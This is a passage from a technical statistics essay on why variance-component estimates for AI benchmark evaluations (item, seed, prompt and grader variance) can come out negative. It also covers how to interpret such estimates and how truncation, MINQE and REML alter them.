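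Pukelsheim (1981), in *On the Existence of Unbiased Nonnegative Estimates of Variance Convariance Components*, gives a condition for when a combination of components, q₁σ₁² + … + qₘσₘ², has an unbiased quadratic estimator that is never negative. The condition assumes that every score has some noise of its own, or something similar. It considers every set of numbers t₁, …, tₘ, some possibly negative, that could replace the true components and still give the scores a legitimate covariance matrix after the fixed part is removed. A covariance matrix is legitimate if no weighted sum of the adjusted scores has a negative variance. The estimator exists exactly when q₁t₁ + … + qₘtₘ is zero or more for every such set.

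With K answers to each item, for example, the item component can fall as low as −σ²(S)/K before any weighted sum of scores has a negative variance. A negative item component means that answers to the same item are slightly negatively correlated. Item variance therefore fails the condition, but seed variance meets it because any value below zero would give some weighted sum a negative variance.

A combination that includes the item variance has an unbiased estimate that is never negative if it also includes at least 1/K of the seed variance. Pukelsheim credits this result to LaMotte in the survey that relates MINQUE to least squares. The smallest such combination, σ²(I) + σ²(S)/K, is the expected variance of the item averages before subtracting the leftover seed noise. The item variance by itself has no unbiased estimate that is never negative.

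*On the Characterization of Nonnegatively Estimable Linear Combinations of Variance Components* (Mathew, 1985) extends this to unequal numbers of answers when there are two components. In the three-item example, its condition requires adding at least a third of the seed variance.

Pukelsheim also proves that for a certain class of models, either the standard methods give an estimate that is never negative or no unbiased quadratic estimator does. Mathew notes that complete tables always belong to this class. Mathew's earlier paper, *On Nonnegative Quadratic Unbiased Estimability of Variance Components* (1984), proves the same result under a weaker condition. So if MINQUE gives a negative estimate for a complete table, there is no point in searching for another unbiased quadratic estimator that is never negative.

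Pukelsheim shows that when a single component has an unbiased estimator that is never negative, the problem always reduces to a trivial one in which that component is the only parameter left. Seed variance is an example. Subtracting each item's average from its scores removes the item effects and leaves only seed noise, but no similar step isolates the item effects.

If the evaluator keeps too little of the data, even seed variance has no unbiased quadratic estimator that is never negative. Sjöberg (2011), in *On the Best Quadratic Minimum Bias Non-Negative Estimator*, considers geodetic measurements whose variance is a sum of two components with known coefficients. If both components affect every measurement independently, neither has such an estimator. A leaderboard that publishes only item averages, based on different numbers of seeds, has the same structure. The average for an item with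 Kᵢ seeds has variance σ²(I) + σ²(S)/Kᵢ, so an unbiased quadratic estimate of either component can be negative.

### Why no other formula avoids it either

Suppose that a formula of any kind, even one more complicated than a quadratic form, gives an unbiased estimate of the prompt variance that is never negative.

An unbiased formula's estimates must average zero when the true prompt variance is zero. If the formula never gives a negative estimate, they can average zero only if they are all zero, so it must give zero for every dataset that could occur (except perhaps for a set of datasets with probability zero). If the true prompt variance is instead 4 (in squared points), the same datasets can occur with different probabilities, and the formula still gives zero for each of them. Its estimates then average 0 instead of 4, so it is biased.

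Somekh-Baruch, Leshem and Saligrama (2016), in *On the Non-Existence of Unbiased Estimators in Constrained Estimation Problems*, prove a general version of this for any quantity whose permitted values have an end point. The proof for prompt variance needs two assumptions:

- Zero is a possible value of the prompt variance.
- Any result that could occur with a positive prompt variance could also occur with none.

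The second assumption holds for normally distributed scores with residual noise, because chance alone can then produce any differences between prompts that a real prompt effect could. It also holds for right-or-wrong scores if the model had some chance of getting each question right and some chance of getting it wrong.

The result holds even if the first assumption fails because no two prompts are exactly equivalent and the true variance is never quite zero. Somekh-Baruch and colleagues extend the proof to bounded ranges that exclude their end point by considering true values that approach it. If an estimator is unbiased at every small positive variance, its average must approach zero as the true variance does.

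The second assumption explains why seed variance can have an unbiased estimator that is never negative, at least when there is no other noise within an item. In that case, answers to the same item can get different scores only if there is seed noise, so a formula can give zero when the scores are identical and a positive number otherwise. But Somekh-Baruch and colleagues show that if the evaluator knew a noise variance was at least some positive number c, no unbiased estimator could always stay at or above c.

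Benchmark accuracy can have the same problem. An average score is an unbiased estimate of accuracy and always lies between 0% and 100%. But on a test with four options per question, an evaluator might assume that every model's true accuracy is at least 25%, the rate expected from guessing. A model that guesses will still sometimes score 22%, and by the same theorem, no unbiased estimate can always be at least 25%.

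So negative estimates result from requiring unbiasedness and are not peculiar to MINQUE. In *Range-Preserving Estimators*, Hoeffding (1994) calls it essential for an estimator to stay within the range of what it estimates. He would rule out any unbiased estimator that doesn't, except for other uses such as significance tests. Under the assumptions above, this rule excludes every unbiased estimator of item, prompt or grader variance. It is therefore an argument against insisting on unbiasedness, but not a reason to prefer mean squares or another unbiased method to MINQUE.

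With right-or-wrong scores, the evaluator has even less choice of estimator. If every item has the same number of answers, the evaluator can summarize the data by counting the items with no right answers, one right answer, two, and so on. Hoeffding noted in 1984 that a quantity has at most one unbiased estimator based on such counts, and that the estimates may fall outside the quantity's range. For item variance, this estimator is the mean-square estimator. With two answers per item, it gives −0.25 if the model gets exactly one of the two right on every item.

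### How often chance alone makes an estimate negative

In a complete table of N items and V prompt variants with one seed per cell, the estimated prompt variance is negative whenever the prompt mean square is smaller than the residual mean square.

If all the effects are normally distributed, the ratio of the two mean squares is 1 + Nσ²(P)/σ²(R) times a random number from an F distribution. That is the distribution of the ratio between two independent estimates of the same variance. Its shape depends on their degrees of freedom, which here are V − 1 and (N − 1)(V − 1). The probability of a negative estimate is therefore

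P( F < 1 / (1 + Nσ²(P)/σ²(R)) )

The percentages below are new calculations from this formula, not published figures. They assume 200 items and a residual variance of 0.1 for scores between 0 and 1. This variance equals 1,000 squared percentage points, close to the 900 in the invented example at the start.

| Prompt variants | True prompt standard deviation 0 | 1 point | 2 points | 3 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
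| 3 | 63% | 56% | 43% | 30% |
| 5 | 59% | 50% | 30% | 16% |
| 10 | 56% | 41% | 17% | 4% |

If prompts make no difference, the prompt and residual mean squares both estimate the residual variance. The prompt mean square is the smaller of the two more than half the time, because it has few degrees of freedom and so its distribution has a long upper tail. Most draws fall below the average, and a few fall far above it.

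A true standard deviation as small as 1 point is realistic. In Messing's MMLU test, accuracy ranged only from 83.9% to 85.3% across the four prompt variants, so their standard deviation was at most about 0.8 points, and some of that would be residual noise. An evaluator who tries five such variants on 200 items, with one seed per cell, should expect a negative estimate roughly half the time.

Adding items makes a negative estimate less likely only if there is a prompt effect. With five prompts and a true prompt standard deviation of 1 point, going from 200 to 2,000 items reduces the probability of a negative estimate from 50% to 14%. With no prompt effect, the probability stays at about 59% for any number of items. Negative estimates still get closer to zero as items are added, because the estimate can't be lower than minus the residual mean square divided by the number of items, N. That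 limit is about −5 squared points with 200 items and −0.5 with 2,000.

### When item variance is the small component

Item variance is usually too large for this to happen when an evaluator scores a single model. But in Wang's paired comparison of two training runs on the 500 tasks of SWE-Bench-Verified, item variance was about 1/36 of the seed variance.

With K seeds per item, the estimate is negative if an F-distributed number with N − 1 and N(K − 1) degrees of freedom is below 1/(1 + K/36). By this calculation, which is also new, the probability of a negative estimate is about 27% with two seeds, between 3% and 4% with five, and around 1 in 5,000 with ten.

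Even with 500 tasks, an evaluator who runs each one only twice can get a negative estimate. More seeds per task reduce the noise in the task averages and give a better estimate of how much noise to subtract.

These percentages are less reliable for right-or-wrong scores, because such scores are not normally distributed and some items have much more seed noise than others. Suppose both models always get the same result on half of the 500 tasks. The difference between the models is always zero on those tasks, so the estimate effectively depends on the other 250. If the item variance is still 1/36 of the seed variance overall, the probability of a negative estimate rises to about 33% with two seeds and 10% with five.

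The prompt calculation is less sensitive to this problem. Each prompt's average covers 200 items, so its residual noise is close to normal even if the individual scores are 0 or 1. The approximation gets worse near 0% or 100% accuracy, where a few items can decide which prompt does best. The calculation also assumes that prompt effects are normally distributed, which is hard to check with only five prompts. If most prompts are equivalent and an occasional one is terrible, the sign of the estimate depends largely on whether the evaluator happened to include a terrible one.

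Negative estimates have already occurred in an AI evaluation. Besides the three models discussed earlier, *CyclicJudge* reports variance components for Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 as tested models. It reports the seed variance of both on MT-Bench as 0.000 because the estimates were negative and the paper follows the usual convention of setting such estimates to zero. Five judges score every conversation in this design, so seed variance is not the residual and its estimate can be negative, unlike in the two-component case.

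*CyclicJudge* takes the zeros to mean that seed variance was negligible compared with the residual. The probability formula supports this if its assumptions hold. With 80 questions and ten conversations on each, the seed mean square has 720 degrees of freedom, far more than the four that five prompts provide. Gemini's residual variance was 0.661. If its true seed variance had been as high as 0.02, the estimate would have been negative by chance only about 1% of the time. However, the item-by-judge interaction, part of the residual here, could also have pushed the estimate below zero.

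## What a negative estimate can indicate

A negative estimate has three possible explanations. The true component may be zero or slightly positive, with chance pushing the estimate below zero. The statistical model may lack a term for some source of variance, which can bias the estimates of other components downward. Or scores that share a level of a factor may really be negatively correlated, as when a high score for one answer to an item goes with low scores for the other answers to that item.

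With enough data, chance is no longer a plausible explanation for a negative estimate. Steinsaltz, Dahl and Wachter (2020), in *On Negative Heritability and Negative Estimates of Heritability*, give the example of weighing water droplets by adding them one by one to a container on an imprecise scale. After a few droplets the container may seem to be getting lighter, but the probability of a negative estimate goes to zero as the number of measurements grows. If the model is missing a term or the scores are negatively correlated, the variance estimate can instead converge to a negative number.

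| Explanation | Estimate as data are added | How to recognize it |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | Approaches the true value, which is zero or positive | The estimate is no lower than chance often makes it |
| Missing term | Can settle below zero | The estimate stops being negative when the model includes the term |
| Negatively correlated scores | Can settle below zero | The estimate stays negative in the fuller model, until the evaluator removes whatever links the scores |

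### Testing for chance

The evaluator can test a negative estimate using the same F distribution that gave the probability of getting one. The test checks whether the ratio of the two mean squares is further below 1 than chance would usually make it if the true component were zero.

With few prompts this test is nearly useless. In the earlier example with 200 items and five prompt variants, the lowest possible estimate is about −5 squared points. If prompts make no difference, chance alone gives an estimate below about −4.4 in 2.5% of evaluations, so almost any negative value is compatible with chance. The test is much better for item variance. With 500 items and two seeds each, an estimate lower than about −0.08 times the seed variance would be equally rare. (If some items have much more seed noise than others, the F test blames the model too readily, and resampling whole items is safer.)

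The usual test of a variance component compares a variance of zero with a positive one, so it counts a negative estimate as support for zero and can't detect a component below zero. Verbeke and Molenberghs (2003), in *The Use of Score Tests for Inference on Variance Components*, explain that a model that permits negative components needs a two-sided test instead. SAS's *The GLIMMIX Procedure* describes the NOBOUND option, which removes the lower limit of zero and makes the test two-sided. The R package lme4, which Messing used, never gives a negative estimate, so its users see a zero and may miss the warning that a negative estimate would provide.

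SAS's *Negative Variance Component Estimates* also lists outliers as a possible cause of negative estimates. One extreme score, such as an 80 typed as 800, raises the item mean square and the seed mean square by about the same amount. The sign of the estimated item variance then depends mostly on how that item's other scores happened to turn out.

### An interaction missing from the model

*CyclicJudge* leaves the item-by-judge interaction in its residual, which lowers its seed estimates. The paper notes that its data could identify this interaction, but that the term would add many parameters (320 for 80 items and five judges). The new calculation below uses the paper's formulas to find how much the seed estimates are lowered.

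The seed mean square compares the ten conversations on one item, after averaging each conversation's scores over the five judges. Each judge's reaction to the item is the same in all ten conversations, so it cancels, and the interaction between item and judge adds nothing to this mean square.

The residual mean square has 799 × 4 = 3,196 degrees of freedom. Of these, 79 × 4 = 316 are for how the differences between judges' average scores vary from item to item. Each judge scores ten conversations per item, so the interaction adds 10s to the expected sum of squares for each of these 316 degrees of freedom. The other 2,880 are for differences between conversations within items, where the interaction cancels. The interaction adds 316 × 10s / 3,196, or 0.989s, to the expected residual mean square.

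The seed estimate is the seed mean square minus the residual mean square, divided by the five judges. So

expected seed estimate = σ²(S) − 0.989s/5 = σ²(S) − 0.198s

The expected estimate is negative if the interaction variance is more than about five times the seed variance. Running more items doesn't help, because it only moves the 0.198 closer to 0.2. The item estimate rises by 0.2s if the judges are a random sample, and doesn't change if they are a fixed panel whose reactions to each item average zero.

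The published seed variance estimates for Qwen, Llama and GPT-5.2 were all positive, but they may be too low. If the interaction variance for GPT-5.2 were 0.2, its true seed variance would be about 0.116 instead of the reported 0.076.

The omission matters more for Gemini 3 Flash, whose seed estimate was negative. If the true seed variance were 0.02, chance alone would rarely have produced a negative estimate, but an interaction variance of 0.1, about 15% of Gemini's residual, would lower the expected estimate to zero. It is hard to say whether 15% is realistic. In Sunkavalli's essay data, where topics correspond to items and essays to answers, the judge-by-topic interaction was only about 4% of the comparable residual, but in Messing's AILuminate data, the item-by-judge interaction was the largest part of the variance of a single score. The zero the paper reports is therefore weak evidence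 that Gemini's answers hardly varied in quality.

Anyone with the raw scores could settle this by splitting the residual into its two parts. The part with 316 degrees of freedom has an expected mean square of σ²(E) + 10s, and the part with 2,880 has σ²(E). If the ratio of the first mean square to the second is clearly above 1, there is an interaction. With this much data, even an interaction variance of 3% of σ²(E) would usually show up. Subtracting only the second mean square from the seed mean square gives an unbiased seed estimate, which equals the average covariance between two judges' scores over the ten conversations on an item. If that estimate is still clearly negative, the missing interaction can't be the whole explanation.

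An unlisted source of variance can bias a MINQUE estimate, as it can one based on mean squares, because MINQUE's unbiasedness conditions cover only the sources that the evaluator lists. The estimate has the form y′Ay, where y is the vector of scores. If V₀ marks which scores share a level of an unlisted source with variance s, that source changes the expected estimate by s × tr(AV₀), which can be negative.

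### Scores with a fixed total

Suppose a grader ranks four answers to each item from 1 to 4, without ties. Every item then has an average of 2.5, so the item mean square is exactly zero. The squared deviations within an item are 2.25, 0.25, 0.25 and 2.25. They add up to 5, and dividing by three degrees of freedom gives a mean square of 1.667. The estimated item variance is

(0 − 1.667)/4 = −0.417

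This number is the same for every possible set of rankings and any number of items, so it isn't due to chance. MINQUE gives the same number because the table is complete. If one answer gets a 4, the others can only get 1, 2 or 3, so the scores on an item are negatively correlated. A single rank has a variance of 1.25, so the correlation between two ranks on the same item is −0.417/1.25, or −1/3.

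If K scores each have variance σ² and every pair has correlation ρ, the variance of their sum is Kσ²(1 + (K − 1)ρ). Since this can't be negative, ρ must be at least −1/(K − 1). The limit is −1 for two scores, about −0.33 for four, −0.25 for five and about −0.11 for ten. Oliveira, Molenberghs and colleagues (2017), in *Negative variance components for non-negative hierarchical data with correlation, over-, and/or underdispersion*, point out that a negative correlation, unlike a positive one, therefore limits the size of a group. For example, an item can have at most five answers whose scores all have a correlation of −0.25 with each other.

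Right-or-wrong scores can also have a fixed total. If an evaluator makes a model give four different answers to a question with four options, exactly one is right. Every item then scores 25%, and the correlation is again −1/3.

A grader that sees four answers side by side may produce a milder version of the same effect, marking an ordinary answer down because it appears next to an excellent one. The evaluator can check this by having the grader score each answer in a separate call. If the item estimate is no longer negative, side-by-side grading was probably the cause.

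### A variance or a covariance

Statisticians have long disagreed about whether a variance component can meaningfully take a value like −0.417. In *The interpretation of negative components of variance* (1954), J. A. Nelder argued that it can. According to Steinsaltz and colleagues, Nelder studied split-plot experiments, which divide large plots of land into smaller ones. In some of these experiments, the error for the large plots was smaller than the error for the small plots within them, which produced a negative component. Nelder attributed this to either sampling error or a model that ignored correlations between measurements, and concluded that "it is the statistician's responsibility to decide which model is more appropriate."

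Nelder (1977), in *A Reformulation of Linear Models*, treats a variance component as the amount by which group averages vary more than the variation within groups would predict, rather than as a variance. This amount can be negative, even in the whole population. Nelder's examples are animals in a litter competing for food, and field blocks that run along a trend in the soil, so that each block has good and bad plots. An evaluator can create a similar effect by dividing a benchmark into test forms with the same mix of easy and hard questions, because the forms' averages then differ less than they would if the questions were drawn at random.

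Verbeke and Molenberghs describe the disagreement as a choice between two models. In the *hierarchical* model, each item has an effect shared by all its scores, and the component is the variance of these effects, so it can't be negative. The *marginal* model describes only the means, variances and covariances of the observed scores. Its component is the covariance between two scores on the same item, which can be negative within the limit above. Oliveira and colleagues stress that a negative variance component is not a negative variance, since "the latter does not exist." *Estimating negative variance components from Gaussian and non-Gaussian data* (Pryseley, Tchonlafi and colleagues, 2011) extends the discussion to scores that aren't normally distributed.

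Other statisticians object to allowing negative components at all. Thompson (1962), in *The Problem of Negative Estimates of Variance Components*, calls variance components "essentially positive parameters" and treats negative estimates as a defect to remove. When Nelder presented the 1977 paper, R. L. Plackett complained that teachers rely on the rule that variances are never negative, partly to show students that a calculation has gone wrong. Frank Yates blamed the σ² notation, which makes a negative value look absurd. Statisticians adopted that notation for the components only after R. A. Fisher had introduced them in 1925 as an alternative to the correlation within groups, just after discussing how negative that correlation can be.

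Bolker (2010), in *Negative estimates of variance component*, suggests avoiding the argument by using a model with nonnegative variances and estimating the negative covariance directly. When the evaluator knows that the scores are linked, this is clearer than reporting a negative "variance". Molenberghs and Verbeke (2011), in *A note on a hierarchical interpretation for negative variance components*, also narrow the disagreement by showing that some hierarchical models produce negative correlations within groups. One simple model draws independent scores for the answers to an item and then subtracts their average from each.

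In the ranking example, reading the item component as a covariance works better than reading it as a variance. The average rank is 2.5 in every dataset, so its variance is zero. The formula for the variance of an average gives zero when the item component is −0.417, because −0.417 + 1.667/4 = 0.

But most evaluations don't resemble the ranking example. In the discussion of Nelder's paper, Dennis Lindley noted that a finite set of interchangeable measurements can have a negative common correlation, while a model with an added random effect allows only a positive one. The lowest possible correlation among K measurements is −1/(K − 1), which approaches zero as K grows. If the evaluator could keep adding scores of the same kind without limit, the covariance can't be negative either, and the two readings agree.

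### Seeds, prompts and graders

Evaluators usually draw each answer in a separate call, so the answers to an item are independent given that item. The covariance between their scores then equals the variance of the success probability across items, which can't be negative. A negative item estimate must therefore come from chance or a wrong statistical model. The true covariance can be negative only if the answers depend on each other, for example because they are ranked against each other or a rule forbids repeating an answer.

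The seed component can be negative in the covariance sense if several graders score every answer. It measures how much more two graders' scores covary when they grade the same answer than when they grade different answers to the same item. Suppose one judge rewards long answers and another penalizes them equally. A long answer then gets a high score from one and a low score from the other, so the covariance is negative. If these two judges are a fixed panel, the negative value correctly describes them. If judges are drawn at random from a large population, opposite preferences can at most cancel on average, so the covariance can't be below zero. Gemini's seed estimate could therefore also reflect real disagreement between the five judges about what makes a good answer.

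The prompt component is the covariance between scores on different items under the same prompt variant. It can't be negative if the model answers each item in a separate call and the items are treated as a sample from an unlimited population. It could be negative if one prompt contains a whole batch of items and the model has a fixed number of tokens for all of them, because a long answer to one item leaves fewer tokens for the rest, similar to the case of Nelder's littermates.

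A small negative prompt component can also be correct when the items are fixed. In Nelder's formulas for finite populations, the mean squares estimate a prompt component equal to the variance of the prompts' true averages on those N items minus σ²(IP)/N, where σ²(IP) is the item-by-prompt interaction variance. With 200 items and an interaction variance of 100 squared points, prompts with identical true averages have a component of −0.5. Adding σ²(IP)/N back gives the variance between prompts on these items, which is zero in this example.

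The estimate of grader variance is always negative if the evaluator first rescales every judge's scores to the same average to remove differences in leniency, because the grader mean square is then zero. With 800 conversations and a residual variance of about 1.5, the estimate would be about −0.002. This is correct for the rescaled scores but doesn't measure how much the judges differed before rescaling, so the evaluator should estimate grader variance from the original scores.

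### Negative heritability

Geneticists have dealt with negative variance estimates for decades. *Heritability* is the share of a trait's variance that comes from the added-up effects of genes, so it is a variance component divided by the total variance. One study of Soay sheep estimated the heritability of horn length at −0.109. According to Steinsaltz and colleagues, the study dismissed this as impossible and inferred that the true value must be small and positive.

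Steinsaltz and colleagues think this was too hasty. A common method for estimating heritability fits a covariance matrix in which the similarity of two individuals' traits depends on how similar their genes are. The model permits negative values of heritability, which mean close relatives have less similar traits than strangers. The lower limit depends on the pattern of relatedness. For groups of K genetically identical individuals, Steinsaltz and colleagues' formula gives a limit of −1/(K − 1), the same as for K scores on one item.

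Around 1960, J. B. S. Haldane described a real case in which mother and child are less alike than unrelated people. In the form of neonatal jaundice he considered, a mother's antibodies attack an antigen in the fetus. A mother who had the disease as a newborn can't have a child with it.

Steinsaltz and colleagues also construct a general model they call phenotypic repulsion. It starts from ordinary genetic effects and then makes close relatives less likely to have similar traits, as when related plants compete for light or identical twins try to be different. If the repulsion parameter exceeds the ratio of genetic to non-genetic variance, the standard estimate converges to a negative number as the population grows. For a trait whose heritability would otherwise be 0.2, that ratio is 0.25. Genes still affect the trait in this model, so a negative estimate doesn't mean the genetic variance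 is zero.

That proof shows that the standard method can give a persistently negative estimate, but not that this often happens in real data. Steinsaltz and colleagues estimated the heritability of the activity of 4,119 genes in 375 people, and many of the estimates were negative. They then adjusted for ten hidden factors, which geneticists use to account for disturbances such as differences between laboratory batches. Many estimates rose and fewer were negative, so a missing term probably caused part of the problem. Many estimates remained negative, but chance would also produce negative estimates, because most of the heritabilities were small and the estimates were imprecise.

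Discarding the negative estimates would have been a serious mistake, whatever their cause, because it would have raised the average heritability from 6.2% with all the genes included to 9.0%. Replacing them with zero would have raised it to 6.6%. *Benchmarking Heritability Estimation Strategies Across 86 Configurations* (2026) kept its 133 negative estimates, out of 844, and didn't treat them as grounds for excluding a method. None of the 60 estimates from the program GCTA were negative, but 54 of the 240 from a combination of two other programs were. This difference suggests that many of the negative values came from the methods and not from the traits.

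Twin studies have the same ambiguity. They infer heritability from how much more alike identical twins are than fraternal twins. If genes had no effect on a trait, the fraternal twins would be more alike about half the time, as *Genetic and Environmental Variation in Continuous Phenotypes in the ABCD Study®* points out. *Estimating the heritability of psychological measures in the Human Connectome Project dataset* found this reversal for two measures that had good test-retest reliability, which makes measurement error a less likely cause. The study could not determine whether the sample was too small or the model of the twins' shared environment was wrong.

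An AI evaluator is better placed to find out what a negative estimate indicates than a geneticist, who can't repeat the development of a pair of twins. The evaluator can easily draw new answers to the same items or have the same judges score old answers separately.

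## Estimators that cannot be negative

An evaluator who attributes a negative estimate to chance still needs a number to report. Several methods always give estimates of zero or more, but all of them are biased, because any unbiased estimator of item, prompt or grader variance can be negative. The methods differ in how biased they are and in what the evaluator has to assume.

The earlier example of 200 items, five prompt variants and one seed per cell makes them easier to compare. Its residual variance is 1,000 squared percentage points (0.1 for scores between 0 and 1), so the residual noise in each variant's average has a variance of 1,000/200, or 5. The sample variance of the five averages therefore has an expected value of σ²(P) + 5, and mean squares and MINQUE subtract an estimate of the 5. (The calculations for this example are new and assume normally distributed effects.)

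### Replacing negative estimates with zero

The simplest remedy is truncation, which replaces a negative estimate with zero and needs no new assumptions. *CyclicJudge* takes the rule from a 1992 textbook by Searle and colleagues.

In a single evaluation, truncating a negative estimate to zero always brings it closer to the true variance, which is never below zero. In the example, truncation reduces the mean squared error by about a third if prompts make no difference.

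Truncation biases the estimate upward because it raises negative estimates to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. With no prompt effect, the untruncated estimate is 5(X − 1), where X is a chi-squared variable with four degrees of freedom divided by 4. When negative values of X − 1 are replaced with zero, its average is 2/e², or 0.271. The average truncated estimate is therefore 1.35 squared points, or 0.000135 on the 0-to-1 scale. This corresponds to a prompt standard deviation of about 1.2 points, when the true value is zero.

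| True prompt standard deviation | True variance, in squared points | Average truncated estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 0 | 1.35 |
| 1 point | 1 | 2.08 |
| 2 points | 4 | 4.61 |
| 3 points | 9 | 9.30 |

The bias is largest when prompts don't matter, and it shrinks as negative estimates become rarer.

For one benchmark, a bias of 1.35 is small compared with the estimate's standard deviation of about 3.5. But averaging over many benchmarks reduces the chance error and leaves the bias. Suppose an evaluator repeats the example on 50 benchmarks, and prompts make no difference on any of them. The untruncated estimates average zero, with a standard error of 0.5. The truncated ones average 1.35, with a standard error of 0.36, which puts them almost four standard errors above zero. The evaluator would report a prompt effect that doesn't exist. Anyone who reports truncated estimates should therefore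 publish the untruncated ones too, so that other people can average them.

### What happens to the other components

Setting a negative estimate to zero can affect the other components, because the mean-square method uses some estimates to calculate the next. Generalizability theory, the branch of educational measurement that splits test scores into variance components, has two ways of handling this. Lee Cronbach and colleagues, who developed the theory, recommended in 1972 using the zero in every later calculation. Robert Brennan's textbook *Generalizability Theory* (2001) instead reports zero but uses the negative value to calculate the other components, so that their estimates stay unbiased.

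An evaluator can also drop the term with the negative estimate and refit the model. In an invented example with many items, two seeds per item and two graders, the mean squares are 12 for items, 4 for seeds within items and 6 for the residual, so the estimated seed variance is (4 − 6)/2, or −1.

| Rule | Item variance | Seed variance | Residual variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the negative estimate | 2.00 | −1.00 | 6.00 |
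| Brennan | 2.00 | 0 | 6.00 |
| Cronbach and colleagues | 1.50 | 0 | 6.00 |
| Drop the seed term and refit | 1.67 | 0 | 5.33 |

Refitting pools the seed and residual mean squares, weighted by their degrees of freedom, because both would measure the same noise if seeds added no variance. W. A. Thompson turned this kind of pooling into a general procedure in a 1962 paper on negative estimates. If seed variance does exist and the estimate was negative by chance, refitting counts it as residual variance. With five prompts and a true prompt standard deviation of 2 points, the same error would affect the prompt term in about 30% of evaluations.

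Pooling does avoid one odd result of truncation. Take the eight answers from earlier that gave a MINQUE item variance of −0.102 and a seed variance of 0.341. Truncating only the item variance leaves a total of 0.341, but a score of 0 or 1 can't have a variance above 0.25. Dropping the item term and refitting gives a seed variance of 0.268, the ordinary sample variance of the eight scores. (That is still slightly above 0.25, but only because the sample variance divides by seven instead of eight.)

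### Quadratic forms that give up unbiasedness

Another approach is to build an estimator that can't be negative. Giving up unbiasedness can also make estimates more accurate. For groups with different amounts of noise, von Rosen and Sinha found that some quadratic estimators of the variance between groups have a smaller mean squared error than standard unbiased ones.

P. S. R. S. Rao and Yogendra Chaubey proposed the closest relative of MINQUE in 1978. (This Rao is not C. R. Rao.) As Chaubey and Mondal recount, they kept the norm that MINQUE minimizes and the condition that shifting all the scores must not change the estimate, but dropped the condition of unbiasedness. The method is called MINQE, without the U. Its estimate of component i is

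wᵢ² qᵢ / cᵢ

where wᵢ is the prior weight, qᵢ is the same quadratic form as in MINQUE, and cᵢ is the number of levels. This is a sum of squares, so it can't be negative.

The formula has a simple interpretation. It predicts the effect of every level and then averages the squares of the predictions. In the prompt example, the predicted effect of a variant is its deviation from the overall average, multiplied by

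h = w(P) / (w(P) + w(R)/200)

This factor shrinks the deviations because some of each deviation is noise. If the evaluator guesses a prompt standard deviation of 2 points, the weights are 4 and 1,000, and h is 4/9. Even if that guess is right, the estimate averages 1.4 squared points instead of 4, because shrunken effects vary less than real ones. If the evaluator guesses 5 points and the true variance is still 4, h is 5/6 and the estimate averages 5.0. The prior weights largely determine this estimate, whereas they have no influence on MINQUE in a complete table.

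Chaubey and Mondal compared the two methods on the blood measurements from sons in 14 families. MINQUE put the correlation between brothers at 0.13, while MINQE put it at about 0.0002. Prior weights made little difference in these data, so the gap comes mostly from dropping the correction for bias. (The family component in this model is a covariance, and the guarantee against negative values applies only to variances.)

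Hartung (1981), in *Nonnegative Minimum Biased Invariant Estimation in Variance Component Models*, puts nonnegativity ahead of unbiasedness. Among the quadratic forms that are never negative, Hartung takes those with the smallest bias, and among those the one with the smallest norm. Such an estimator always exists. If a nonnegative unbiased estimator exists, as it does for seed variance, the method gives an unbiased estimate.

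"Smallest bias" needs a definition, because the bias depends on the unknown components. Suppose the expected estimate of prompt variance is t₁σ²(P) + t₂σ²(R). An unbiased estimator has t₁ = 1 and t₂ = 0. If the evaluator instead makes (1 − t₁)² + t₂² as small as possible without allowing negative estimates, the solution with N items is

t₁ = N²/(N² + 1) and t₂ = N/(N² + 1)

With 200 items, t₁ is 0.999975 and t₂ is almost exactly 1/200. The estimator is then practically the sample variance of the five prompt averages, with no noise subtracted. If prompts make no difference, its average is 5 squared points, nearly four times the bias of truncation.

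Sjöberg weights the two parts of the bias by the guessed sizes of the components, which reduces this problem if the guesses are good. Sjöberg still prefers MINQUE in general because it is unbiased, and suggests the biased estimator when MINQUE gives a negative estimate. But switching between the two makes the estimate jump, so less variation between prompts can give a larger estimate of prompt variance. With Hartung's version in the example, the estimate would be just above 0 if the prompt averages varied slightly more than expected from noise alone, and just below 5 if they varied slightly less. If prompts have no effect, the average estimate under this rule is about 3.0, more than twice the average with truncation.

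### REML and the singular fit

Corbeil and Searle (1976) noted in *Restricted Maximum Likelihood (REML) Estimation of Variance Components in the Mixed Model* that REML gives the mean-square estimates in many, if not all, balanced designs. Boustanifar and Mansouri rely on this when they calculate their components from mean squares and describe them as REML estimates.

The two methods give different results when a mean-square estimate is negative. The likelihood is then highest at a value below zero, so programs that allow only valid variances return zero. In the prompt example, constrained REML gives the same prompt variance as truncation, with the same bias. It then estimates the other components by finding the values that best fit the scores when that variance is zero. In the invented example with two graders, this gives the same numbers as dropping the term and refitting.

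The R package lme4 reports such a result as a *singular fit*, which means that the estimated random effects have no variation in some direction, for example because one variance is estimated as exactly zero. A reader who sees only 0.00 in a table may conclude that prompts don't matter. Gelman (2011) warns that this is usually wrong, because a zero typically means the data contain little information about the variance, not that they show it to be close to zero.

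In the prompt example, a REML estimate of zero is compatible with differences between prompts that would matter on most leaderboards, even though the five prompts have nearly equal averages. The estimate is zero if the prompt and residual mean squares are exactly equal, but a true prompt standard deviation of 4.8 points would still produce a prompt mean square that small or smaller 5% of the time. Even if the prompt mean square is only half the residual mean square, the corresponding limit is 3.0 points.

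A tutorial published in 2025 has a zero that needs the same caution. Huebner, Skar and Huang, in *Mixed Model Generalizability Theory*, analyzed 419 texts by schoolchildren, which two trained raters had scored on eight five-level scales. With the mean squares they print, the estimated rater variance is

(16.34 − 0.41 − 17.15 + 0.15) / (419 × 8) = −0.0003

Huebner and colleagues report a rater variance of 0.00 and conclude that the raters differed very little in their standards, averaged over students and scales. The averages support this for these two raters, who were only about 0.1 points apart. But two raters leave a single degree of freedom, so we can learn almost nothing from the zero about how much other trained raters would differ. The zero also hides a disagreement on the eighth scale, where a separate analysis gives a rater variance of 0.21, or a gap of about 0.65 points between the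 raters. The paper gives no rule for negative estimates, but the choice of rule hardly matters here because no other component depends on the rater estimate.

In incomplete tables, the choice between methods also affects the positive estimates. William Swallow and John Monahan's *Monte Carlo Comparison of ANOVA, MIVQUE, REML, and ML Estimators of Variance Components* (1984) simulated groups of unequal size with two components, one between groups and one within them. It compared five estimators by their bias and mean squared error, after setting negative estimates to zero:

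| Estimator | Result |
|---|---|
| Mean squares | Good, except with very unequal groups and a between-group variance larger than the within-group variance |
| Maximum likelihood | Excellent when the between-group variance is less than half the within-group variance |
| MIVQUE with the mean-square estimates as prior weights | Adequate |
| REML | Not enough of an improvement on the previous method to justify the extra iterations |
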